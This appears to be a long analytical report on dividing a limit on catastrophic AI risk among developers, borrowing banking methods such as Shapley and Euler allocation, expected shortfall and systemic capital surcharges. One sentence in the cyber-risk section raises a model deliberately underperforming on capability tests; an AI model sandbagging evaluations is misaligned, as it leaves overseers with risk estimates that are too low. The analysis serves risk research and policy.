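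Neither measure establishes causation. Adrian and Brunnermeier acknowledge this about their measure, which also picks up outside shocks that hit all banks, and they conclude that it should not guide systemic taxes. Acharya and colleagues do propose a tax. Their case is stronger if the harm depends on banks' total capital shortfall, because each bank's shortfall is then part of the harm, whatever caused it. Their case is weaker if one bank's failure causes other banks to fail.

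### Shapley shares of a banking system

*The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) uses the Shapley rule, which averages the risk a bank adds to each possible group of other banks. Unlike ΔCoVaR figures, the resulting shares add up to the total risk. MES is a special case if a regulator defines each group's risk as its average loss in the whole system's worst cases. A bank then adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley share equals its Euler share. The Shapley and Euler rules differ if each group's risk is measured in its own worst cases.

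They tested the rule on invented banking systems, measuring total risk as expected shortfall in the worst 0.2% of cases. One system had 20 equally large banks in two groups of ten. When the first group became more exposed to a common factor, such as a recession, that group's share of the total risk rose from 44% to 60%, and the system's expected shortfall rose from 4.0% to 6.8% of the system's size.

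Another system had three big banks with 40% of all assets. They accounted for 43% of the risk when five small banks held the remaining assets, and 68% when 25 did, though their own size and chance of failure were the same. With 25 small banks, total risk fell from 9.8% to 9.2% because the small banks' failures partly averaged out, but a disaster now nearly always involved a big bank. A bank's share of risk therefore generally grows faster than its size. In a sample of 20 real institutions, Tarashev and colleagues found that size, probability of failure and exposure to common factors were each an imperfect guide to an institution's share of risk.

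### Moving capital changes the risk

A bank that divides its economic capital among business lines usually treats the total risk as given. A regulator that moves capital between banks changes that total, because a bank with more capital is less likely to fail and to bring down others. Gauthier, Lehar and Souissi (2010), in *Macroprudential capital requirements and systemic risk*, therefore looked for capital levels at which each bank's capital equals its share of the risk that remains once those levels are in force. If $C$ lists the banks' capital, $\Sigma(C)$ is the resulting distribution of losses and $f$ is the allocation rule, the solution is a fixed point:

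$$C^*=f(\Sigma(C^*)).$$

They studied Canada's six largest banks, which held over 90% of the country's banking assets, using confidential data from 2008 on loans and on what the banks owed each other. Their network model starts with a severe recession and simulates a million sets of loan losses. A bank that falls below its required capital ratio sells assets, which lowers prices and causes losses at the other banks. A bank that fails cannot fully repay the others, so they may fail too.

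To find the fixed point, they calculated the shares at existing capital levels, moved each bank's capital 40% of the way towards its share, and ran the model again. They repeated this until the changes became negligible, which took about 20 rounds. Total capital stayed the same throughout. They also repeated the exercise with a Merton model, which estimates each bank's assets from its share price and does not include contagion.

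| Capital set by (probabilities in %) | Network: average bank fails | Network: five or six fail | Merton: average bank fails | Merton: five or six fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual levels | 9.09 | 7.13 | 10.01 | 0.48 |
| Equal regulatory ratios | 8.94 | 7.22 | 9.74 | 0.49 |
| Covariance with the system | 7.34 | 5.93 | 5.51 | 0.48 |
| With-without, scaled | 7.24 | 5.63 | 5.09 | 0.46 |
| Shapley, expected shortfall | 7.22 | 5.64 | 6.40 | 0.51 |
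| ΔCoVaR, scaled | 8.28 | 6.69 | 3.59 | 0.28 |

In the network model, the Shapley rule lowered both the average bank's risk of failure and the risk of a general collapse by about a fifth, with no additional capital. The covariance rule made every bank safer, including one that gave up 8% of its capital. That bank's probability of failure fell from 7.27% to 7.19% because the other banks were less likely to cause it to fail. If risks spread between AI developers in a similar way, a developer could gain from accepting a stricter limit as part of a general reallocation.

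The Merton results are less encouraging. Under the Shapley rule, the average probability of failure fell only because one bank's dropped from 38% to 16%. The risk of a general collapse hardly changed under any rule except ΔCoVaR.

The repeated rounds of calculation mattered most for ΔCoVaR. In the network model, a single ΔCoVaR calculation at existing capital levels missed the fixed point by an average of 73% of a bank's capital, compared with 4% for the Shapley rule. A single calculation could also move capital in the wrong direction. In the Merton model, one bank needed 0.3% more capital at the Shapley fixed point, but the single calculation would have cut its capital by 3.9%. A regulator of AI developers might also have to recalculate. A developer's share of a risk limit does not absorb losses as capital does, but if it forced the developer to shrink, users might move to another developer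 and raise that developer's risk.

The same models that set the capital levels also predicted these gains. Gauthier and colleagues also assumed that banks would not change their lending in response. They compared the network model's recommendations with later share price losses. Banks that needed more capital under the model tended to suffer larger losses in the summer of 2008, but the comparison covered only six banks.

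### Disagreement between models

The strongest evidence against using these measures for regulation concerns their reliability. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James, Valenzuela and Zer, 2016) applied several standard forecasting models to the same data and compared the highest risk estimate with the lowest. The estimates were similar in calm periods but diverged in crises, when regulators most need them to agree. The same four researchers found in *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?* (2016) that estimation error alone prevents two leading measures from reliably identifying the most dangerous banks.

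*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures* (Benoit, Colletaz, Hurlin and Pérignon, 2013) found that different measures identify different US firms as the most important, and that the rankings largely match simpler ones based on market risk or on how much each firm owed. This fits the test by Acharya and colleagues, in which leverage predicted losses better than marginal expected shortfall (MES).

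The same measure can rank firms differently depending on which market prices are used to calculate it. Acharya and colleagues also calculated MES for 40 firms from credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against a firm's default. The resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.23 with the ranking from share prices. They suggest that swap prices may contain additional information about losses on a firm's assets, or that the expectation of government rescues may distort them.

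The Canadian study's results varied widely with the model used. Under the Shapley rule, the bank with the largest increase in the Merton model needed 28% more capital in that model, but only 4% more in the network model. *Macroprudential Regulation and Systemic Capital Requirements* (Gauthier, Lehar and Souissi, 2010), an earlier version of the study that used only a network model, put the largest change for any bank at 50%. The later version put it at over 70%, but at only 25% in the network model.

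Gauthier and colleagues addressed the concern about model error by testing each model's capital levels in the other model. The Merton model's Shapley levels still reduced the average probability of failure in the network model, from 9.1% to 7.5%. The network model's Shapley levels barely reduced it in the Merton model, from 10.0% to 9.8%. With ΔCoVaR, the Merton model's levels raised the average in the network model to 12.1%. They concluded that adopting a system-wide view matters more than choosing the best rule. Their results support this for most of the rules, but the ΔCoVaR result shows that a poor combination of rule and model can make the system less safe.

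Tarashev and colleagues suggest averaging the shares from several models. Because the Shapley rule is linear, this gives the same shares as averaging the models' risk estimates and then dividing the result. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share.

### What regulators did instead

Regulators chose a simpler method in 2011, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision introduced a capital surcharge for global systemically important banks. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets and depends on a score with five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity and international activity. For each indicator in these categories, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks. They then average the results to get the score, which they express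 in hundredths of a percent.

A bank with 4% of the sample's total in every category scores 400. Scores from 330 to 429 carry a surcharge of 2%, and scores from 430 to 529 carry 2.5%. A bank with €1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €5 billion of capital if its score rose from 429 to 430. The Euler rule does not work at sudden jumps like this, which also give a bank a strong reason to trim its score to just below a boundary.

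The surcharges do not divide a total, and the method needs no joint distribution. Supervisors can check the indicators against banks' accounts, and a bank can work out how to lower its score. But the scores are relative, so if every bank in the sample doubled in size, no score would change, even though a crisis could do far more harm. The scores also do not measure whether two banks of the same size would fail together or separately.

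The United States calculates a second score and applies whichever surcharge is higher. The second method drops the category for services that are hard to replace and adds one for short-term wholesale funding, which is borrowing from large investors who can withdraw it quickly. It also uses fixed multipliers instead of shares of the sample's total, so a bank's score can rise even if all banks grow at the same rate.

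This funding score currently divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets. The US proposals of March 2026, which would also replace the largest banks' internal models, would remove that division. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the change, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns.

In an invented example, one bank has $300 billion of short-term funding and $1,500 billion of risk-weighted assets, and a rival has $150 billion and $500 billion. The present method divides short-term funding by risk-weighted assets, which gives 20% for the larger bank and 30% for the smaller one, so the smaller bank looks more dangerous. If the method used short-term funding alone, the larger bank's figure would be twice as high as its rival's. The larger bank could do more damage if its lenders withdrew, but the smaller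 one depends more on such lenders, so each has a reasonable argument for the formula that favours it.

The surcharge rules and the rest of the package were not yet final at the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

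## What risk models and expert estimates say about catastrophic AI risk

To divide a limit on catastrophic AI risk by the Euler rule, a regulator would need the joint distribution of harms from all sources. No such distribution exists yet, but researchers have modelled particular kinds of attack, asked experts for probabilities, and measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. Each could supply part of what the regulator needs.

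### A risk model for cyberattacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method for turning an AI model's test results into an estimate of harm. A companion study from the same month, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies it to cyberattacks. The steps are:

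1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives hundreds of possibilities, and the cyber study kept nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by states.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these values for attackers without useful AI, from incident reports and other data.
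4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate what an AI model can do.
5. Ask experts how the values would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation.

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each launch 20 attacks a year, and an attack has four steps with success probabilities of 50%, 50%, 40% and 50%. Each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them gives the attack's overall probability of success, 5%. If each successful attack costs the victim $1 million, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI lets each group launch 30 attacks a year and raises the overall probability of success to 8%, the expected damage rises to $240 million.

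The cyber study used the Shapley rule to divide such increases among their causes. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of its own increase. In the example, the additional attempts account for 46% of the increase and the higher success probability for 54%. The study therefore already applies an allocation rule from banking to AI risk, but it divides the increase in one scenario among contributing factors, not total risk among developers.

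Experts judge what benchmark results imply about probabilities. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

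Collecting estimates from experts is slow. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. Those nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which required about 50 estimates from each of them. To compare all nine scenarios, the researchers used language models in place of experts.

AI available in late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to lower the risk in the other two, partly because the language models' estimates had narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed high values that pull up an average. On the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language models' estimates. The human estimates also became more spread out, with heavier tails, as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against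 using their exact numbers for decisions.

### The worst simulations are not the worst years

A regulator would be wrong to calculate expected shortfall from the distribution that the simulation produces. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the average annual damage. The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about that average, but doesn't measure how much worse a bad year is than a good one. The worst 1% of runs are therefore the most pessimistic estimates of average damage. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it probably underestimates risk when losses have heavy tails, and they recommend modelling extreme risks separately.

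The method also leaves out much of the dependence an allocation needs. It can include a known common cause, such as the attackers' skill. Copulas could represent dependence with no known cause, but the researchers left them out of the cyber example for simplicity. They also did not link the number of attackers to the probability of success, though more people would presumably attack if attacks succeeded more often. They had to give up breadth for detail, so the scenarios' risks do not add up to the total risk.

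If testers miss some of a model's abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, the estimates for every scenario will be too low. The total would then be too low even if the percentage shares were right.

The cyber study also leaves out developers, so its calculation doesn't depend on which company made the AI system. It assumes that attackers have complete access to the system's dangerous capabilities, either because they got around the safeguards or because they modified an openly available model.

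### Baseline harm and AI-enabled harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same approach to propose common thresholds for AI companies. For each attack pathway $j$, they multiply the yearly number of attempts $N$, the probability of success $P$ and the harm per success $h$. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this product with AI and without it, summed over the pathways:

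$$\Delta H=\sum_j\left(N_j^{\mathrm{AI}}P_j^{\mathrm{AI}}h_j^{\mathrm{AI}}-N_j^{0}P_j^{0}h_j^{0}\right).$$

In their baseline for password theft, 10% of 80 million attempts a year succeed, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. If AI increased attempts by a tenth and raised the success rate to 12% (both invented figures), the total would be $105.6 billion, of which $25.6 billion would be AI-enabled harm.

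Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that public access to an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year. The calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves as illustrations.

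The sum can be calculated without a joint distribution only if the pathways do not overlap. These overlap because stolen passwords can be the first step of a ransomware attack, so the sum could include the same damage twice.

The method produced no usable number for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there are no data on how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Experts can refine their estimates but, unlike cybersecurity researchers, they can't correct them against later incidents.

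Automated AI research needed a different approach because it is not an attack, and Anterola and colleagues consider modelling its possible harms "not currently feasible". They instead propose a threshold based on speed, which a model would cross if AI progress became at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the best score by an Anthropic model rose 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview's release. That is 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 before, so progress was 2.7 times faster, which is below the threshold.

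A regulator could not add this threshold to the cyber estimate, because it measures a rate of progress, not an amount of harm. But faster AI research would make the other risks worse, since defenders would have less time to prepare for each new model. Part of the risk therefore comes from the combination of faster research and the other risks, as with the fuel leak and the spark, and separate estimates for each type of harm would miss it.

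### What experts and forecasters estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible like democracy. Assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest-ranked risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, had an average estimate of 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so individual estimates could vary much more widely.

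The chance of at least one catastrophe can depend heavily on the joint distribution of the risks. The panel gave all 24 risks probabilities above 5%. If 18 were exactly 10%, the other six were exactly 5%, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 89%. Without assuming independence, the panel's figures imply only that it is between 21.5% and 100%. The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk.

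The $100 billion threshold may explain some of the high probabilities. If it counts losses accumulated over several years, the cost of the additional cybercrime in Anterola and colleagues' central estimate would pass it in about 18 months.

Estimates are lower for larger disasters, but they differ just as much. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate for such a disaster by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, and 12% among AI experts. The medians for one by 2030 were 0.01% and 0.35%, a 35-fold difference.

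A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard University event, used a similar question. The audience gave much higher answers than the researchers, which the study attributes partly to self-selection and to changes in the wording.

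| Who answered | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 272 experts, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | Median 12% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
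| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |

The researchers' mean answer is three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A regulator that used the mean would therefore have three times as much risk to divide as one that used the median.

More surveys may not narrow this range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that answers change substantially with how a question is framed, and that experts have no track record on artificial general intelligence to show whose probabilities to trust. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' AI forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from individual experts' stated uncertainty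 about their own answers.

Forecasts could still supply some information about dependence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked the same panel, along with superforecasters and members of the public, many questions about specific scenarios of AI progress. Suppose progress has a 20% chance of being fast, and two kinds of catastrophe each have a probability of 4% if progress is fast and 0.25% if it is slow. Each then has an overall probability of 1%. If nothing else links them, the chance of both is 0.0325%, more than three times the 0.01% it would be if they were independent. A regulator could build a simple joint distribution this way, though it would include only the common causes that forecasters had considered.

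### Why 241 similar answers are not 241 opinions

Language models' estimates vary much less than researchers' do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the 2023 survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the models' answers was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers'.

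Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Their average would have a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points if the models were independent experts, but they learned from much of the same text, which probably included published surveys on this question. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Newer models agreed even more closely, which could reflect greater knowledge or more shared training data.

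A standard formula shows how much this matters. If $n$ opinions are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent opinions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. If that figure applied to Kauk's 241 models, they would be worth about 1.3 independent opinions.

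### How often models make the same mistakes

Shared errors also matter because two developers' models might fail in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims. They measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim. If the models' error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, this happens with probability

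$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second comes from correlation. Judging by their written answers, pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time.

Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' judgments directly from their internal activity. Here too, using models from different families did little to prevent shared mistakes. With one method, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across families, but shared errors were only slightly less common across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second method, they were slightly more common across families.

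Combining many models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A regulator might try to use these correlations for two developers, X and Y. X has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and Y has a 2% chance, and each catastrophe would kill one million people. The table shows each developer's share of the 99% expected shortfall, in millions of deaths.

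| Correlation between the events | Both happen (% of years) | X's share | Y's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.26 (different model families) | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.38 |
| 0.36 (same family) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.52 |
| 0.70 (nested, the highest possible) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At a correlation of 0.26, the two events happen together 19 times as often as they would if independent. Two rare events almost never coincide by chance, so correlation accounts for 95% of the joint catastrophes here, compared with about half of the shared errors in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. An error in the correlation would therefore affect the estimate of joint catastrophes much more than the estimate of shared test errors.

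### Benchmark errors and tail dependence

There are good reasons not to use benchmark correlations in this way. Accepting a false claim is a common and usually harmless error, while a catastrophe also requires someone or something to cause it and defences to fail. Two models could share most of their factual errors but have different safeguards, or make different factual errors but be vulnerable to the same attack.

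Even a correlation between actual losses would not be enough. Expected shortfall depends on tail dependence, which describes how likely one source is to have an extreme loss when another does:

$$\lambda=\lim_{\alpha\to1}P\big(L_Y>\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L_Y)\,\big|\,L_X>\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L_X)\big).$$

For jointly normal losses with a correlation of 0.5, this conditional probability is about 24% at the 95% level, 13% at the 99% level and 5% at the 99.9% level, and it approaches zero at higher levels. With a Student t copula, another common model, it stays above 25% at every level if the correlation parameter is the same and there are four degrees of freedom. Ordinary data may not distinguish the two models, but their probabilities differ about fivefold at the 99.9% level.

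People's behaviour can also create dependence between different models' failures that no benchmark measures. An attacker who gets around one model's safeguards will probably try the same method on the others, which makes joint failures more likely. Publicity about the first attack can reduce that likelihood, because the other developers may fix the flaw in time.

### Are rough numbers good enough?

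Rough estimates are most useful when a decision does not depend on their exact values. Anterola and colleagues compare their estimate of $67.9 billion a year with $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's legal definition of a catastrophic AI risk, although that threshold applies to a single incident, not a yearly total. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the estimate falls to $13.6 billion. If defensive AI also cancels all the added harm from low-skill attacks, about $3.7 billion remains. A regulator could therefore be wrong about both the cost of cybercrime and the effect of defensive AI and still conclude that the harm from public access would exceed $1 billion, although the estimates for more skilled attacks also rest on illustrative inputs.

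Explicit numbers are also easier to correct. Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they gave one cybersecurity expert to review, and the expert objected to all three. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, researchers know something in it is wrong. A government that refuses to use numbers still has to decide which systems to allow, but its assumptions about risk are harder to challenge.

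Dividing the total this way is harder to justify than estimating it, because the regulator would have to defend each developer's share against that developer. X's share in the table ranges from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on a correlation that nobody has measured. X could hire experts to argue that the events are independent, Y could hire others to argue that they are nested, and there would be no record of past catastrophes to settle the dispute.

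The additive limits described earlier would avoid the dispute over correlation. But a regulator would still need a credible upper estimate of each developer's risk, and the current models estimate risk by attack scenario rather than by developer.

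## Proposals for risk budgets, capital charges and marginal-risk tests in AI

Several proposals for limiting AI risk resemble parts of the banking method. Some give a developer or a system a risk budget, and one would make AI companies hold capital as banks do. Several companies already compare a new model's risk with that of models on the market. None of these proposals or practices uses a joint distribution to divide total risk among developers.

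### A risk budget for one developer

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start from a risk tolerance, which they define as the total risk society is willing to accept from AI systems. They would prefer to express it as probability times severity, but in the short term it could combine a probability with a described scenario, such as a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A developer can then treat the tolerance as a budget and spend it on capabilities. For example, a company that wanted a model with better coding skills might allocate more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks.

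The developer itself divides the budget. Campos and colleagues advise it to consult experts and weigh each capability's expected benefits and the company's strategy, but they give no formula and no term for correlation. Senior managers make the decisions, and a chief risk officer advises and challenges them. This resembles the arrangement inside a bank, because one management team can cut back one activity to make room for another.

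The developer turns its limits into pairs of measurable thresholds. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the developer cannot reach that level, it has to stop development until it can. A share of this budget limits what a company may build, whereas a business line's capital is there to cover losses after they happen.

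Suppose a developer divides a 1% yearly risk budget into 0.6% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for biological weapons. The total stays within 1% however the two risks are correlated, as long as neither capability makes the other more dangerous. But coding skills might well help someone design a pathogen, and separate estimates could miss that added risk.

A larger problem is that each budget covers only one developer, while the tolerance is for the total risk to society. If ten developers each adopted a 1% yearly limit for the same kind of catastrophe, the total yearly risk could be as high as 10%, or 9.6% if the events were independent. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the tolerance through a democratic process, but no regulator does so for AI.

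They follow the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Because this limit is a rate, nobody has to divide it among airlines. An airline that doubles its flights is allowed twice as many expected accidents, and the industry's total grows with traffic. A rate suits aviation because a flight hour is a clear unit of exposure and most crashes are separate events. AI has no such agreed unit, and thousands of copies of one model could fail together.

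### Budgets for data, hardware and models

*CENTRY* applies a budget to a single AI system after its release. It defines risk $R$ as expected harm and divides it among the system's data ($D$), hardware ($H$) and models ($M$):

$$R\approx R_D+R_H+R_M,\qquad B=B_D+B_H+B_M.$$

Here $B$ is the budget, and each component should stay within its own part of it. The first sum is only approximate because the components interact. *CENTRY* uses a rating procedure to include the interactions in the three shares, but does not derive the shares from a rule such as Euler or Shapley.

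The choice of rule would matter a great deal. A model cannot run without hardware and could not have learned anything without data, so removing the model, the hardware or the data removes the whole risk. The with-without contributions therefore add up to three times the total, as in the earlier case of systems that are dangerous only together. The Shapley rule would give each component a third. A procedure that assigned 80% to the data would also satisfy the equation, and the operator might then spend most of its effort on cleaning data.

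The approximation can also hide an overrun. Suppose a budget of $10 million of expected harm a year is split into component limits of $3 million, $2 million and $5 million, and the estimated component risks are $2.5 million, $1.5 million and $4.5 million. The estimates add up to $8.5 million. If the true risk is $10.5 million, the system exceeds its budget although every component appears to comply. *CENTRY* therefore requires the budget to cover any amount by which the true risk exceeds the sum of the component risks. If that error could reach $2 million, the components could use only $8 million. Somebody would still have to estimate how large the error could be.

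The estimates change as the system runs. A monitor has access to the system's inputs and actions but not its internal workings. It predicts the next interaction, measures how improbable the actual one was, infers which component's risk could explain the surprise, and updates its model.

In a simplified example, exactly one component is at fault, with initial probabilities of 50% for the data, 10% for the hardware and 40% for the model. The system then does something that has a 5% probability if the model is at fault and a 1% probability otherwise. Bayes' rule raises the model's probability to 77% and lowers the data's to 19%. *CENTRY* instead estimates a continuous level of risk for each component, and it can learn which behaviour points to which cause from incident reports, audits and experiments. The monitor can respond by restricting a dataset, reducing computing power or changing the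 model.

Banks also update trading risk frequently, which is an advantage over a single assessment before release. But ordinary interactions provide much better evidence about ordinary faults than about a catastrophe that has never happened. *CENTRY*'s safety guarantees also depend on well-calibrated probabilities and on interventions that work. Its estimates leave out some of the dependence between components, which affects the probability that at least one component exceeds its limit, though not a sum of expected harms.

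### Capital reserves for AI companies

A former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI has proposed that AI labs hold capital in proportion to misalignment risk, the risk that their models act against human intentions. In the trader's view, today's labs resemble bank trading desks before 2008. Labs pay their safety researchers partly in stock, which gives the researchers a reason not to slow the company down. A capital requirement would make misalignment expensive before anything went wrong, and investors would value labs with riskier models less.

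The trader illustrated the idea with three tiers. The reserve is a percentage of the revenue from selling a model's output.

| Type of model | Share of outputs with formal proof | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, with verified limits on outputs | High (over 80%) | 1–3% |
| General, with standard tests and outside attacks passed | Partial | 5–10% |
| Highly capable, with reasoning that nobody can verify | Low or none | 20–35% or more |

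A lab with $10 billion of revenue would free $1.7 billion if its reserve fell from 25% of revenue to 8%. At a 15% annual cost of capital, it would save $255 million a year, a substantial reward for safer design.

This resembles a regulator's table of risk weights more than economic capital. The charges need no allocation rule because each lab's charge doesn't depend on what the other labs do. Two labs whose models share a flaw would hold the same reserves as two labs whose models have unrelated flaws. Revenue is also a poor measure of exposure. A lab that gave away a dangerous model, or used it only internally, would have no revenue from it and so hold no reserves against it.

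One reader objected that banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, while people who worry about misalignment mostly fear extinction and the loss of livelihoods. AI labs also do not lend money to the rest of the economy. The trader agreed that the non-financial risks mattered more, but thought financial pressure was probably the only "stick" policymakers had. Fines were an alternative, but the trader doubted that labs would set money aside for them. Regulators could also charge the companies that use AI, so that labs would have to compete on alignment as well as on intelligence and cost.

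The reader's objection is strongest when a loss would exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a lab has $50 billion of assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the lab can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that each year on a safeguard, even one that would remove the whole risk. If a regulator made it raise another $20 billion of capital, its expected loss would rise to only $70 million a year. No amount of capital could compensate people who were killed, and the extra $20 billion would raise the share of the harm covered from 1% to only 1.4%.

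A reserve could still pay for smaller accidents, and the cost of holding it would discourage risky models. For the largest risks, a yearly fee equal to expected harm would work better because the company would pay before any disaster, and the amount it owed would not be limited by its assets. Acharya and colleagues based part of their proposed bank tax on the same principle. But the $5 billion fee would depend entirely on the 0.1% estimate, and published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe can differ more than thirtyfold.

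### Marginal risk is a with-without contribution

AI companies already use marginal risk, a measure that corresponds to a banking formula. Its baseline can be human experts, an earlier year's technology, or competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety frameworks of thirteen organisations and found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors.

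Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set stricter conditions, under which it would have to confirm the competitor's release, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Meta treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that model.

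When the baseline includes every other developer's models, marginal risk is exactly the with-without contribution, which is total risk with the model minus total risk without it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. A pre-AI baseline assumes a world without modern AI, such as one with the technology of 2023, so it gives something close to a model's stand-alone risk. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

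A reader of *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gave an example that shows how much the baseline matters. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to succeed decides everyone's fate, and there is a 90% chance that its AI is not safe. With $n$ developers, the probability of disaster is

$$0.9\,(1-0.2^{\,n}),$$

which is 72% for one developer, 86.4% for two and 89.28% for three. The table extends the example to four ways of measuring each developer's part.

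| Measure (percentage points) | First | Second | Third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with no AI | 72.00 | 72.00 | 72.00 | 216.00 |
| Compared with earlier developers | 72.00 | 14.40 | 2.88 | 89.28 |
| Compared with all other developers | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 8.64 |
| Shapley share | 29.76 | 29.76 | 29.76 | 89.28 |

Removing any one of the three developers would lower the 89% risk by less than 3 percentage points. Their marginal contributions add up to less than a tenth of the total, an extreme case of the undercounting proved earlier for banks. If several developers offered attackers exactly the same dangerous help, each one's marginal contribution would be zero, however large the total risk.

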